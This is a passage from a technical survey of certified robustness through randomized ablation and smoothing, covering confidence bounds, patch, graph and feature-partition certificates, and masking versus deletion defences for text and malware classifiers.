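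### Several labels and many inputs

The bound also assumes that the defender did not use the same sample to choose the label, so Cohen and colleagues use separate samples for selection and estimation. Wang and colleagues, who study attacks that tamper with training data, describe a variant that takes the winning label and its count from the same sample. If two labels are equally probable, either may lead by a wide margin in the sample by chance, so the probability of a false bound is up to 2α instead of α. The defender can use one sample for both purposes by computing a bound for every label and allowing each an error probability of α/C, where C is the number of labels. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the probability that any bound fails to at most α.

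The gap condition needs the same correction for its joint bounds, and with many classes each bound gets only a small part of α. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using 1 − L as an upper bound on every rival's probability. They observed that a single rival usually received most of the remaining votes, so the bound was usually only slightly loose. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead partitions the classes efficiently to obtain joint intervals with exact coverage.

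The chance of a false certificate also grows with the number of inputs. If a filter tries to certify 1,000 messages independently, each at α = 0.001, the probability of at least one false certificate can be as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues divide α equally among the test inputs, so that all the certificates hold with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,000 messages, this allows each certificate an error probability of one in a million, and the two-word certificate needs 98 unanimous votes instead of 49. The increase is modest because the required number of votes grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

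Without such a correction, the proportion of false certificates among those issued may be much higher than α, because α limits the error for each message tried, whether or not it receives a certificate. Suppose a filter tries 10,000 messages, of which only ten meet the condition. The others could yield about ten false certificates, as many as there are true ones.

A researcher who reports certified accuracy needs less than a guarantee for every test image. If the procedure certifies Y of m images for the correct label at some radius, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

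(1/(1−α)) · ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1−α) ln(1/η)/m) − ln(1/η)/(3m) )

With 500 images, α = η = 0.001 and a reported accuracy of 49%, the formula gives about 48%. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible in their experiments and reported uncorrected figures. The formula requires errors on different images to be independent. If the researcher reuses one set of masks for all the images, the formula doesn't apply, but the Bonferroni correction still does.

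### The certificate and the vote in use

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, which is defined by the exact vote shares. A working filter only approximates g, by drawing a new sample for each message and choosing a label based on those votes. It can therefore return the wrong label for an altered message even if the certificate is true.

Suppose a two-class filter gives the 20-word message the right label with a true share of 87%. This is enough to certify a radius of 2, though a worst-case attack on two words lowers the share to about 50.2%. The smoothed classifier still returns the right label at that share, but a filter that takes 1,000 votes and returns the majority label will be wrong about 45% of the time.

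Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure to limit this error. It compares the two most frequent labels and returns the leader only if a statistical test rules out a tie at level α. With 100 votes split between two labels and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 67. For any fixed input, the procedure returns a label different from g's with probability at most α. But an attacker who can submit many altered messages gets a new chance of causing an error with each one, and the chance of error also accumulates for an agent that takes a vote at every step.

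Prediction usually needs far fewer samples than certification. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues predicted with 100 samples in 0.15 seconds per image and certified with 100,000 in 110 seconds. Their prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the images the procedure abstained on with 100 samples were ones the smoothed classifier got wrong anyway, so using so few samples reduced accuracy only slightly.

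Those photographs were unaltered, but Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause frequent abstentions within the certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie. In the example with a share of 50.2%, the prediction procedure would abstain on almost every attempt with 1,000 votes. This matters if abstaining causes problems, for instance if a person has to review each unclassified message. They suggest certifying a radius within which the top label keeps a margin over its rivals. For ablation, this means adding the margin to the condition. To return the right label 99.9% of the time with 1,000 votes, the two-class filter needs a share of about 60% after the attack, which requires about 97% before it. With 10,000 votes, 90% before the attack is enough.

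Prediction and certification can also disagree because they use different samples. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 samples for prediction and 4,000 for certification, at 95% confidence. In the unlikely case of a disagreement, they report the predicted label with a certified radius of zero.

### Deciding when to stop

The Clopper–Pearson bound requires the defender to fix n in advance. Computing L after every vote and stopping as soon as it is high enough makes a false bound more likely, because each calculation adds its own chance of error. Ten calculations at α = 0.001 can raise the chance of a false bound to almost 1%. If the defender continues indefinitely, L is certain to exceed the true share eventually, unless that share is 0 or 1.

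Voráček describes two situations in which a fixed n is inconvenient. After ten votes, it may already be clear that the defender won't get a certificate, so the remaining 99,990 are wasted. In the other situation, 100,000 votes fall just short of a certificate, and the defender cannot run another test because the first has used up the permitted error. Giving up early solves part of the first problem and never creates a false certificate. For example, a defender who has planned 100 votes and needs 97 can stop at the fourth dissenting vote.

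The defender can use a confidence sequence to stop early with a certificate or to continue beyond the original plan. This is a series of intervals, one after each vote. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval contains the true share. One of Voráček's constructions updates the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. The interval computed after 2ᵏ votes may miss the true share with probability at most α/(k(k+1)). These limits are α/2 after two votes, α/6 after four, α/12 after eight and so on, and they add up to α. Between updates, the last interval remains valid.

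With this schedule, the lower bound in the two-word example is 0.847 after 64 unanimous votes, below the required 0.868. After 128 unanimous votes it is 0.918, so the defender can stop and issue a certificate. If some votes differ, the defender can continue sampling to 256, 512 or more votes, and the bound remains valid. A fixed plan would take only 49 votes, but the defender would need to know beforehand that they would be unanimous.

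Voráček also shows that, in the long run, a confidence sequence need not be much wider than an interval for a fixed number of votes. With n votes fixed in advance, the width of the interval shrinks roughly as √(ln(1/α)/n). The best possible confidence sequence after t votes shrinks as √((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t), and ln ln t grows very slowly, reaching only about 2.4 at 100,000 votes. The schedule based on powers of two achieves this rate up to a constant factor, whereas dividing α among all the votes would replace ln ln t by ln t. A second construction, based on betting strategies, gives bounds similar to Clopper–Pearson.

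Researchers are still working to reduce the computation that sampling requires, mostly for images with Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the typical requirement at tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input and describes earlier work that uses fewer, with a limited reduction in the certified radius. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a surrogate for estimating the radius, lists methods that use fewer samples for easy inputs than for ambiguous ones and methods that reuse information from related classifiers. It also states that indicators of a prediction's reliability that take little compute do not provide a certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification after training and cites earlier findings that relatively few samples already give useful certificates.

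These methods help ablation less when the base classifier is nearly unanimous, because a thousand votes then come close to the ceiling. They could save more votes on inputs whose true share is just above 1/2 + Δ. If the share exceeds that threshold by one percentage point, the two-word certificate needs on the order of 10,000 votes, and halving that margin roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

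## 2020 to 2024: ablating patches, nodes and partitions

The hit probability depends on how many elements stay visible and on which ones stay visible together. The 2019 method selects each pixel separately, which suits an attacker who can alter pixels anywhere in an image. Many attackers are more confined. A sticker on a stop sign changes one compact region of a photograph, and the owner of a social media account controls all of one profile but no others. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers obtained much larger certificates against such attackers by matching the unit of ablation to what the attacker controls.

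### One block of an image

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, consider an attacker who can repaint one m × m patch anywhere in an image. A 5×5 patch changes 25 pixels, so a pixel-wise certificate of radius 25 covers it. But that certificate must also cover every other choice of 25 pixels, which few images achieve. With 25 of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image visible, Δ is about 0.465, so the correct class needs more than 96.5% of the votes. The classifier labelled 68.28% of the images correctly but had certificates for only 13.28%. With 50 visible pixels, Δ is about 0.718 and no image can have a certificate. Certificates are possible only with 27 or fewer visible pixels.

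Block smoothing keeps a single square of s × s pixels and hides the rest. The block may start at any pixel and wraps around the edges, so an image of h × w pixels has hw possible blocks. To count the blocks that overlap the patch, consider the horizontal direction first. The patch covers columns i to i+m−1, and a block that starts at column x covers x to x+s−1. They share a column exactly when x lies between i−s+1 and i+m−1, which gives m+s−1 starting columns. The same count holds for rows, so

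Δ = (m+s−1)² / (hw)

A 5×5 patch overlaps 16² = 256 of the 1,024 possible 12×12 blocks, so Δ is 0.25. If the 144 visible pixels were scattered instead, Δ would be about 0.98.

The table compares these methods for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. The accuracies are from Levine and Feizi's experiments, and the hit probabilities follow from the formulas.

| What stays visible | Pixels kept | Δ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
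|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scattered pixels | 25 | 0.465 | 68.3% | 13.3% |
| 50 scattered pixels | 50 | 0.718 | 74.7% | 0% |
| One 5×5 block | 25 | 0.079 | 57.0% | 39.6% |
| One 12×12 block | 144 | 0.25 | 86.4% | 56.1% |
| One band of 4 columns | 128 | 0.25 | 83.7% | 57.4% |

The two rows with 25 visible pixels show the effect of shape most directly. Scattered pixels give higher accuracy, probably because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. But a small block certifies three times as many images, because a patch rarely overlaps it. The rare overlap also makes it possible to use a larger block, which recovers the lost accuracy.

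The last row is for a variant that keeps a vertical band of s columns. A patch overlaps m+s−1 of the w possible bands. On a separate test set, bands of 4 columns certified 57.58% of the images, with 83.82% accuracy. The best earlier patch certificate, which follows the range of possible values through the network layer by layer, certified 30.3%, with 47.8% accuracy. The earlier method did better on MNIST, certifying 60.4% of the digits compared with 52.44%. On ImageNet, where no earlier result existed, bands certified 13.9% of images against patches of 42×42 pixels.

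The count for bands does not depend on the height of the patch, so the certificate also covers an attacker who repaints five adjacent columns from top to bottom, 160 pixels in all. The 12×12 blocks can protect an image against changes to 25 adjacent pixels, but not against changes to four pixels placed far apart. Each pixel lies in 144 blocks, so four distant pixels affect 576 of the 1,024 blocks and could overturn even a unanimous vote.

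### Counting every vote

A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 blocks or 32 bands, so the defender can classify all of them. The vote shares are then exact, and the certificate holds with certainty instead of with probability 1 − α. An attacker gains nothing by predicting the masks, because the defender uses every mask and the count of affected votes holds wherever the patch lies. The certificate also applies to the exact classifier in use, so resampling cannot change the label.

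Exact counts also make the gap condition easy to apply. With bands of 4 columns and a 5×5 patch, the attacker can change 8 of the 32 votes, so the winner needs a lead of at least 16 votes, or 17 if a tie would go to its rival. A class with 21 votes is therefore safe if no rival has more than 4, whereas under the majority condition it would need more than 24 votes.

Levine and Feizi also computed certificates by sampling bands at random, with 10,000 votes per image at 95% confidence. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.4%, compared with 57.4% when every band voted once. They attribute the difference to estimation error, but the sampled version also used the stricter majority condition. That condition probably accounts for much of the loss, because with 10,000 votes the allowance for estimation error is less than one percentage point of the vote share.

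Because the counts are exact, the base classifier can also abstain on a band or vote for several classes without adding estimation error. On MNIST, where many bands are entirely black and would otherwise produce arbitrary votes, this raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, where every band contains some image content, the gain was under one percentage point.

Classifying and certifying 5,000 CIFAR-10 images took 31 seconds on one graphics processor with bands and 851 seconds with blocks. With scattered pixels, there are far too many possible masks for this approach.

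### Whole nodes of a graph

A graph neural network labels the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each layer updates every node using messages from its neighbours, so with two layers a label depends on nodes up to two links away. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who controls up to ρ nodes and can change all of their features.

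Earlier certificates for graphs counted individual features. If each node has 1,000 features, a certificate for 100 changed features does not cover even one node. Scholten and colleagues therefore hide all the features of a node together, replacing them with a fixed token that the network learns during training. The certificate then does not depend on the number of features per node. Researchers later ablated words and bytes in the same way, and then whole documents and memories.

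*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* hides each node independently with probability pₐ, so the probability that at least one of ρ attacked nodes remains visible is Δ = 1 − pₐ^ρ. This has a negligible advantage over keeping exactly k elements when inputs are long, but the advantage matters in small graphs. In the paper's example with ten nodes and one visible on average, independent hiding can certify up to 6 attacked nodes, while keeping exactly one node can certify only 4. When exactly one node is visible, each attacked node can affect a different tenth of the votes. Independent hiding sometimes shows several attacked nodes in the same ablation, where together they can affect only one vote. However, about 35% of the ablations show no nodes, which makes a near-unanimous vote for the correct label harder to obtain.

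The 2019 bound treats the classifier as a black box. Scholten and colleagues gain more by using the paths along which messages travel. They also delete each link at random with probability p_d. An attacked node then affects the label only if its features are visible and at least one path to the target is intact. For a node joined to the target by a single path of ℓ links, the probability of this is

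(1 − pₐ)(1 − p_d)^ℓ

One of their experiments used pₐ = 0.794 and p_d = 0.31. The probability is then 0.206 for the target node itself, 0.142 for a direct neighbour and 0.098 for a node two links away. If every attacked node is two links away and has a single path to the target, the certificate can cover at most 6 of them, compared with 3 when the defender only hides features. Where there are several paths, the researchers use an upper bound on the probability, and they assume that the attacker picks the nodes most likely to reach the target.

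Removing some links before classification left fewer paths, which improved the certificates while accuracy stayed at 80%. The guarantee then assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with the removal. Certification needed about 2,000 votes and 17 seconds on a citation graph of 2,810 papers, compared with a million votes and up to 25 minutes for an earlier method based on individual features. Hiding less during training than in use also gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness, whereas the 2019 experiments hid the same amount in both.

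Hiding features does not protect against inserted nodes, because a new node changes the graph even when its features are hidden. Deleting links can protect against them, since a disconnected node sends no messages. But computing the certificate requires knowing how the inserted nodes connect to the target, and an attacker who can add links freely can create any number of new paths.

Hiding a node completely discards more information than necessary if the attacker can change it only slightly. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker can change at most r entities, such as nodes or pixels, by a bounded total amount. The defender selects each entity with probability p, adds noise only to the selected ones, and tells the base classifier which they are. With probability p^r, the selection includes every altered entity, and an existing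 certificate for the noise limits how far the vote can move. Otherwise, the proof assumes the worst case. Selected entities still give the classifier some information, and the researchers report better combinations of accuracy and robustness on images and graphs. If the attacker can make changes of any size, noise offers no protection and hiding the whole entity is better.

### One vote for each set of features

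Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, do without random masks. They divide the features into T sets that do not overlap and train a separate model on each set. Every model casts one vote. A changed feature belongs to only one set, so it can change at most one vote, and moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If the winner A has v_A votes and the runner-up B has v_B, the certified radius is

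r = ⌊(v_A − v_B − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to B and 0 otherwise. With 25 models, 18 votes for A and 3 for B give a radius of 7.

The certificate also covers tampering with training data, because each model learns only from its own features. Suppose every feature comes from a different sensor and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker can falsify that sensor's value in every training example and in the input to be classified, but still affects only one vote. Randomized ablation trains a single base classifier on all the features, so the same attacker could corrupt every vote.

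At the same retention rate, a partition has a smaller maximum certified radius than random masks. With 20 models that each see 5% of the features, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 10, whereas random masks allow 13. This is because, in the worst case for a partition, each changed feature falls into a different set and so affects a different vote, while random masks sometimes expose several changed features in one vote.

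Hammoudeh and Lowd nevertheless report larger median radii than randomized ablation: 12 pixels against 10 on MNIST, 13 against 10 on CIFAR-10, and 4 features against 1 on a table of weather data. Their method was up to 3,000 times faster. It has no sampling error, and each model can specialise in the fixed set of features it receives, while the base classifier in randomized ablation has to classify inputs under any mask.

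Some of the larger radii come from a run-off election. The first round finds the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher, including models that first voted for a third label. An attacker must either push the winner out of the top two or overturn the second round, and the certificate uses whichever takes fewer changes. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's example with four models and three labels, ordinary voting certifies no changes and the run-off certifies one.

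The best way to divide the pixels into sets also depends on the attack. According to Pal and colleagues, the best division for images gave each model equally spaced pixels, so that every model saw parts of the whole picture. A 5×5 patch could then change as many as 25 votes. Using square tiles at least four pixels wide would reduce that to at most four votes, but each model would see only one small area of the picture.

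### More information from the same votes

Jia and colleagues kept the random pixel masks of 2019 and improved the calculation. Every vote share is a whole number of masks divided by C(d, k), the number of possible masks, so they round the lower bound on the winner's share up to the next possible value and the upper bound on a rival's share down. For the 20-word message with 4 visible words, the possible values are 1/4,845 apart, and rounding can occasionally determine whether the message is certified. For images, the values are so close together that the researchers found the effect of rounding negligible.

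The measurable gain came from estimating every label's share, which made it possible to use the gap condition. Certified accuracy at radius 5 rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 with 50 visible pixels, and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet with 1,000 visible pixels.

They also certify that a label stays among the k most frequent, which is useful when a search engine or recommender shows several results. Suppose that the correct label has 50% of the votes, its rivals have 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and Δ is 0.25. An attack can reduce the correct label to 25% and raise the strongest rival to 45%, so the correct label could lose first place. But it would drop out of the top three only if three rivals each had at least 25%, or 75% together. The three strongest have 40% and can gain at most 25 points in total, so the label stays in the top three. At radius 5, the certified accuracy for the top three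 labels was 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 69.2% on ImageNet.

### A classifier without votes

Box-NN, a classifier by Pal and colleagues, can certify a label without so many classifications. It stores labelled boxes, each of which specifies a range of permitted values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image receives the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one. So if the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with a different label is at distance d₂, the label cannot change as long as the attacker alters fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels. If these distances are 40 and 67, for example, altering up to 13 pixels cannot change the label.

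Computing this certificate takes one comparison with each box and no sampling. On MNIST, its median radius is 13 pixels, which is larger than that of the 2019 ablation method. The version by Jia and colleagues reaches 10, and partitions reach 9 with ordinary voting and 12 with run-offs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the median is 22, compared with 16 for the 2019 method.

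Pal and colleagues argue that Box-NN benefits from the geometry of the data, which voting methods do not use. They prove that if a classifier withstands ε changed pixels on most images, then at least one class must lie mostly in a region whose volume is at most C·exp(−ε²/n), where n is the number of pixels and C depends on the classifier. This constraint is weak at the radii in the experiments, because the exponential factor is still about 0.81 for 13 changed pixels out of 784. The evidence for using geometry therefore comes mainly from the measured certificates. Box-NN does better at most radii, but some settings of the voting methods certify more images at small radii.

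## 2020 to 2024: text, bytes and edit distance

The methods described so far assume that every input has the same fixed positions. This doesn't hold for sentences and computer files, where an attacker can insert or delete elements as well as change them. Certificates for text first covered substitutions, and it took several years to extend them to insertions and deletions.

### From synonym tables to masked words

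*SAFER* builds its vote by replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms. Its threat model allows only synonyms from a fixed table, so the defender has to know which synonyms the attacker will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023, *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*) consider this unrealistic, because some attack programs accept up to 50 alternatives for a word, others generate alternatives with a language model, and others misspell words.

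RanMASK, whose first version appeared in 2021, applies the 2019 ablation method to words. It replaces randomly chosen words with the mask token, which BERT-like models have already seen because they are trained to predict masked words. Because texts differ in length, RanMASK masks a fixed percentage of the words instead of leaving a fixed number visible. The attacker may replace a word with anything, including a misspelling.

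The method worked better for classifying text by topic than by sentiment. On AG News, which sorts short news items by topic, the smoothed classifier was still 91.1% accurate with 90% of the words masked. On SST2, a set of favourable and unfavourable sentences about films, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 83.3% with 70% masked. With 90% masked, the base classifier could not learn the task. Zeng and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a few words, which heavy masking usually hides.

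### The factor β

RanMASK also changes the bound. The 2019 proof assumes that an attacker can take away every vote from a copy that shows a changed word. But some of those votes went to other labels in the first place, so the label under attack cannot lose them. If D is the set of changed positions and T the set of visible ones, the label c loses at most

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ, where β = Pr(f labels the masked x as c, given that T hits D)

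This inequality is correct. The remainder, p_c(x) − βΔ, is the share of all copies that hide every changed word and vote for c. An attack on D cannot change those votes, so if their share exceeds one half, it cannot change the label either.

β depends on D, which the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over many random sets of words. The average was very close to p_c(x), so they used the observed vote share in place of β in their certificates. The two had to agree because every masked copy shows the same number of words. A random set of d words is therefore equally likely to include a visible word from any copy, and the average of β over all such sets is exactly p_c(x). This holds for every text and every classifier, and the average gives no information about the set of words that would do the most damage.

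RanMASK can issue a false certificate for the 20-word message with 4 visible words. Suppose that the message's label has 80% of the votes, or 3,876 of 4,845, and that the attacker may replace two words. With β = 0.8, the remainder is 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.368, or about 0.505, so RanMASK issues a certificate. Now suppose that two words strongly indicate the label, so that all 1,785 copies showing either of them vote for it and β is 1 for this pair. An attacker who replaces both words can leave the label with 2,091 votes, or 43%, so the certificate is false.

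More samples would not help, because the estimate converges to the wrong quantity. A RanMASK certificate that uses the estimated β is therefore an approximation, and it is least reliable when the label depends on a few words, which are the words an attacker would choose. Setting β to 1 restores the 2019 guarantee. A valid certificate with a smaller β would need an upper confidence bound that holds simultaneously for every set of words an attacker could change. A 38-word news item has 501,942 different sets of five words.

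The paper's radii have another problem, which does not depend on β. The ceiling on the radius still applies, because the protected votes all come from copies that hide every changed word. With 40% of the words masked, this ceiling rules out a certificate for even one changed word, but the paper reports a median of one word at that rate on AG News and at 20% on SST2. The likely cause is the printed procedure, which raises the number of changed words until the condition fails and then returns that number instead of the one before it. If the experiments followed this procedure, the best medians are four words on AG News and one on SST2, rather than the reported five and two. *MaskPure* (2024), which also replaces β by the vote share, reports a median of one word with 10% masked. The same ceiling rules this out if a changed word stays visible in the other 90% of copies.

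A later paper, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), keeps a factor of this kind. It fills masked positions with synonyms and multiplies Δ by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the meaning is after the substitution. It uses γ to limit both how much the leading label can lose and how much rival labels can gain. But a rival's gain depends on how the base classifier responds to the attacker's words, and samples from the original text cannot show this. A γ below 1 therefore needs a justification that covers every permitted altered text.

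### Measured robustness of masking

Zeng and colleagues argue that masking rarely leaves all the changed words visible, and that those left are often too few to mislead a classifier. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that rank texts. This argument is not part of the certificate's proof, but it may explain why masking also helps against attacks beyond the certified radius.

On AG News, an attack called TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an unprotected classifier to 15.8% and that of RanMASK to 55.1%. When RanMASK averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, its accuracy under attack was 42.7%. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of voting to its effect on the attack, which searches for words that shift the score, because vote counts are sometimes a poor guide to which words do so. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially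 Robust Text Classifications* (2023) concludes that the robustness of random masking came largely from obstructing the attack, the same weakness that Athalye and colleagues had exposed in image defences. In its experiments, a randomly masked model resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as it averaged over more copies.

### One inserted word

Suppose that a complaints filter has a valid RanMASK certificate for "the parcel arrived late again", and the attacker puts "sadly" in front.

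| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the | parcel | arrived | late | again | |
| Altered | sadly | the | parcel | arrived | late | again |

Inserting "sadly" moves every original word one place. If positions 2 and 4 stay visible, the base classifier receives "parcel" and "late" from the original sentence but "the" and "arrived" from the altered one. Hiding "sadly" does not make the copies identical, because one has five positions and the other has six. The proof relies on identical copies, so it does not cover the altered sentence, however large the certified radius is.

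### Why deletion is enough

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem by deleting elements instead of masking them. It deletes each element independently with probability 1 − q and joins the remaining ones in their original order, leaving no gaps. When "sadly" is deleted, the original and altered sentences therefore produce the same fragments with the same probabilities.

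The proof shows that random deletion alone is enough to defend against insertions and substitutions. Suppose an attacker turns x into x′, and let z be the sequence of elements that the attack leaves unchanged. Let a be the number of elements of x outside z, and b the number for x′. Let s be the probability that f gives label c to a random fragment of z.

With probability (1−q)^a, the random deletion removes all a elements of x that are not in z. What remains is a random fragment of z, which gets label c with probability s. In the other cases, at most every fragment gets label c. Therefore

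p_c(x) ≤ (1−q)^a · s + 1 − (1−q)^a

For x′, the deletion removes the b extra elements with probability (1−q)^b, and in the worst case no other fragment gets label c:

p_c(x′) ≥ (1−q)^b · s

Solving the first inequality for s and inserting the result into the second gives

p_c(x′) ≥ (1−q)^(b−a) · (p_c(x) − 1 + (1−q)^a)

Huang and colleagues take z to be a longest common subsequence of x and x′, the longest series of elements that appears in the same order in both. This makes a and b as small as possible.

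Each deletion by the attacker adds one to a, each insertion adds one to b, and each substitution adds one to both. After r edits of any kind, neither number exceeds r. As long as the bound is positive, it falls when a or b grows, so the worst case is a = b = r, which corresponds to r substitutions:

p_c(x′) ≥ p_c(x) − Δ, where Δ = 1 − (1−q)^r

This is the hit probability for independent ablation, and the majority condition applies unchanged. If L is the lower confidence bound on the winning label's share, the certified edit radius is

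r = ⌊ log(3/2 − L) / log(1−q) ⌋

For a 20-word message with a fifth of the words kept, Δ is 0.36 for two edits, slightly less than the 0.368 for two substitutions when exactly 4 words stay visible. Covering insertions and deletions as well as substitutions therefore doesn't increase Δ, but the base classifier now has to work without knowing where words are missing.

The proof also covers some attacks of more than r edits, because it only requires that neither a nor b exceed r. A certificate of radius 3 holds against an attacker who deletes three words and inserts three others elsewhere, which can amount to six edits. It also holds if the attacker moves three words to new places.

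### A test on malware

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where attackers insert, delete and overwrite bytes to make harmful programs look harmless. The base classifier was MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, here up to 2 MB. The main dataset, Sleipnir2, contains malicious Windows programs from a public collection and presumably harmless ones from a Windows machine with over 300 software packages. They trained MalConv on randomly shortened files and set its threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files. They certified almost 14,000 test files at 95% confidence.

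| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. A certificate of that size requires about 97.4% of the votes to agree, though each vote relies on only one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be highly redundant, or that file size and the frequency of certain bytes survive deletion. The detection task may therefore be unusually easy for this method. On VTFeed, a dataset from a commercial threat-intelligence service, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

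The researchers obtained larger radii for malware by lowering the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file from 50% to 5%. An attacker must then push the malicious share below 5% to evade detection. This makes it easier to get a harmless file flagged, but attackers rarely want that. The median radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones, and error rates barely changed. When the researchers deleted whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, the median radius was 137 instructions, each of which may contain several bytes.

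A radius of 128 bytes is useful against some real attacks. In a sample of files, 83% of the matches found by a widely used set of detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with fewer edits than that. Two published attacks that alter file headers typically change 17 and 58 bytes. Other attacks far exceed the radius. One moves blocks of code and changes about 17 KB, and another appends about 2 MB from harmless programs.

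Outside the certified radius, the results were mixed. With 97% of the bytes deleted, the code-moving attack succeeded on 56.7% of the Sleipnir2 files, compared with 73.8% for the unprotected detector. The appending attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 54.1% on Sleipnir2 but rose from 76.2% to 100% on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suspect that so much added material obscures the evidence of malice.

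### Masking against deletion

On malware, when deletion and masking hid the same share of bytes, deletion had the higher certified accuracy at every radius, even against substitutions alone. This contrasts with images, where Levine and Feizi had found that marking the hidden pixels helped the base classifier. The formulas differ too little to explain the gap. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause is training, because a file made up almost entirely of mask symbols gives the network little to learn from. Training on masked files converged more slowly, and each pass through the data took about five times as long because masking does not shorten the input.

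The malware certificate handles two classes. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues extended it to any number of classes by also bounding how much a rival class's probability can rise. This gives the gap condition, p_A − p_B ≥ 2Δ, with the same Δ = 1 − (1−q)^r. They compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five sets of English texts, using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, as the base classifier for both. The table shows the settings they selected.

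| Dataset | Average words | Masking: accuracy, median radius | Deletion: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| Spam-assassin (e-mail) | 228 | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

Deletion was more accurate than masking on the four datasets with longer texts, but less accurate on the short news items. The researchers suggest that masking helps on short texts because it preserves their length, which is informative, while hundreds of mask symbols in a long text may confuse the model.

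The same radius also covers more texts under edit distance. Huang and colleagues counted the altered texts that each certificate covers and found that on LUN, where both median radii are 6, the deletion certificate covers at least 2,000 times as many as the masking certificate. When they ran attacks, deletion was more robust than masking in 38 of 50 tests, but its advantage was less consistent against attacks that insert or delete words. Those attacks motivated the method, and its proof covers them at small radii.

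### A separate certificate for each operation

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) treats four operations separately. Its noise acts on word vectors or on their order.

| Attacker's operation | Random disturbance used by the defender |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | Substitute synonyms, choosing close ones more often |
| Reorder words | Shuffle positions, with all orders equally likely |
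| Insert words | Add Gaussian noise to the word vectors |
| Delete words | Set each word vector to zero with a fixed probability |

Zhang and colleagues' synonym scheme responds to a weakness they see in *SAFER*, which draws all listed synonyms with equal probability. A certificate is valid whatever probabilities the defender chooses, but distant synonyms can confuse the base classifier and so reduce the number of certified texts. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across three datasets, two types of model and five attacks.

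That figure is hard to compare with those for deletion, because Text-CRS measures some changes as distances between vectors and others as shifts in position. Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their comparison, arguing that once its guarantees are converted to edit distance, the radius is zero for any text longer than two words. The usefulness of Text-CRS therefore depends on how well its own distances describe the changes an attacker can make. Edit distance already covers reordering, since moving a word is a deletion followed by an insertion.

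### The paraphrase objection

All these certificates count changed words or bytes, but an attacker can rewrite a text completely without changing its meaning. A scammer could replace "your parcel is waiting pay the fee here" with "we are holding a package for you settle the charge below". The messages share only the word "the" and are ten edits apart. A certificate of radius 10 requires q below 6.7%, which would leave the base classifier about half a word of the original on average. *CluCERT* criticises masking certificates as ineffective against attacks that preserve meaning. Its own certificate filters the random copies by meaning, but it still limits the number of words the attacker may change.

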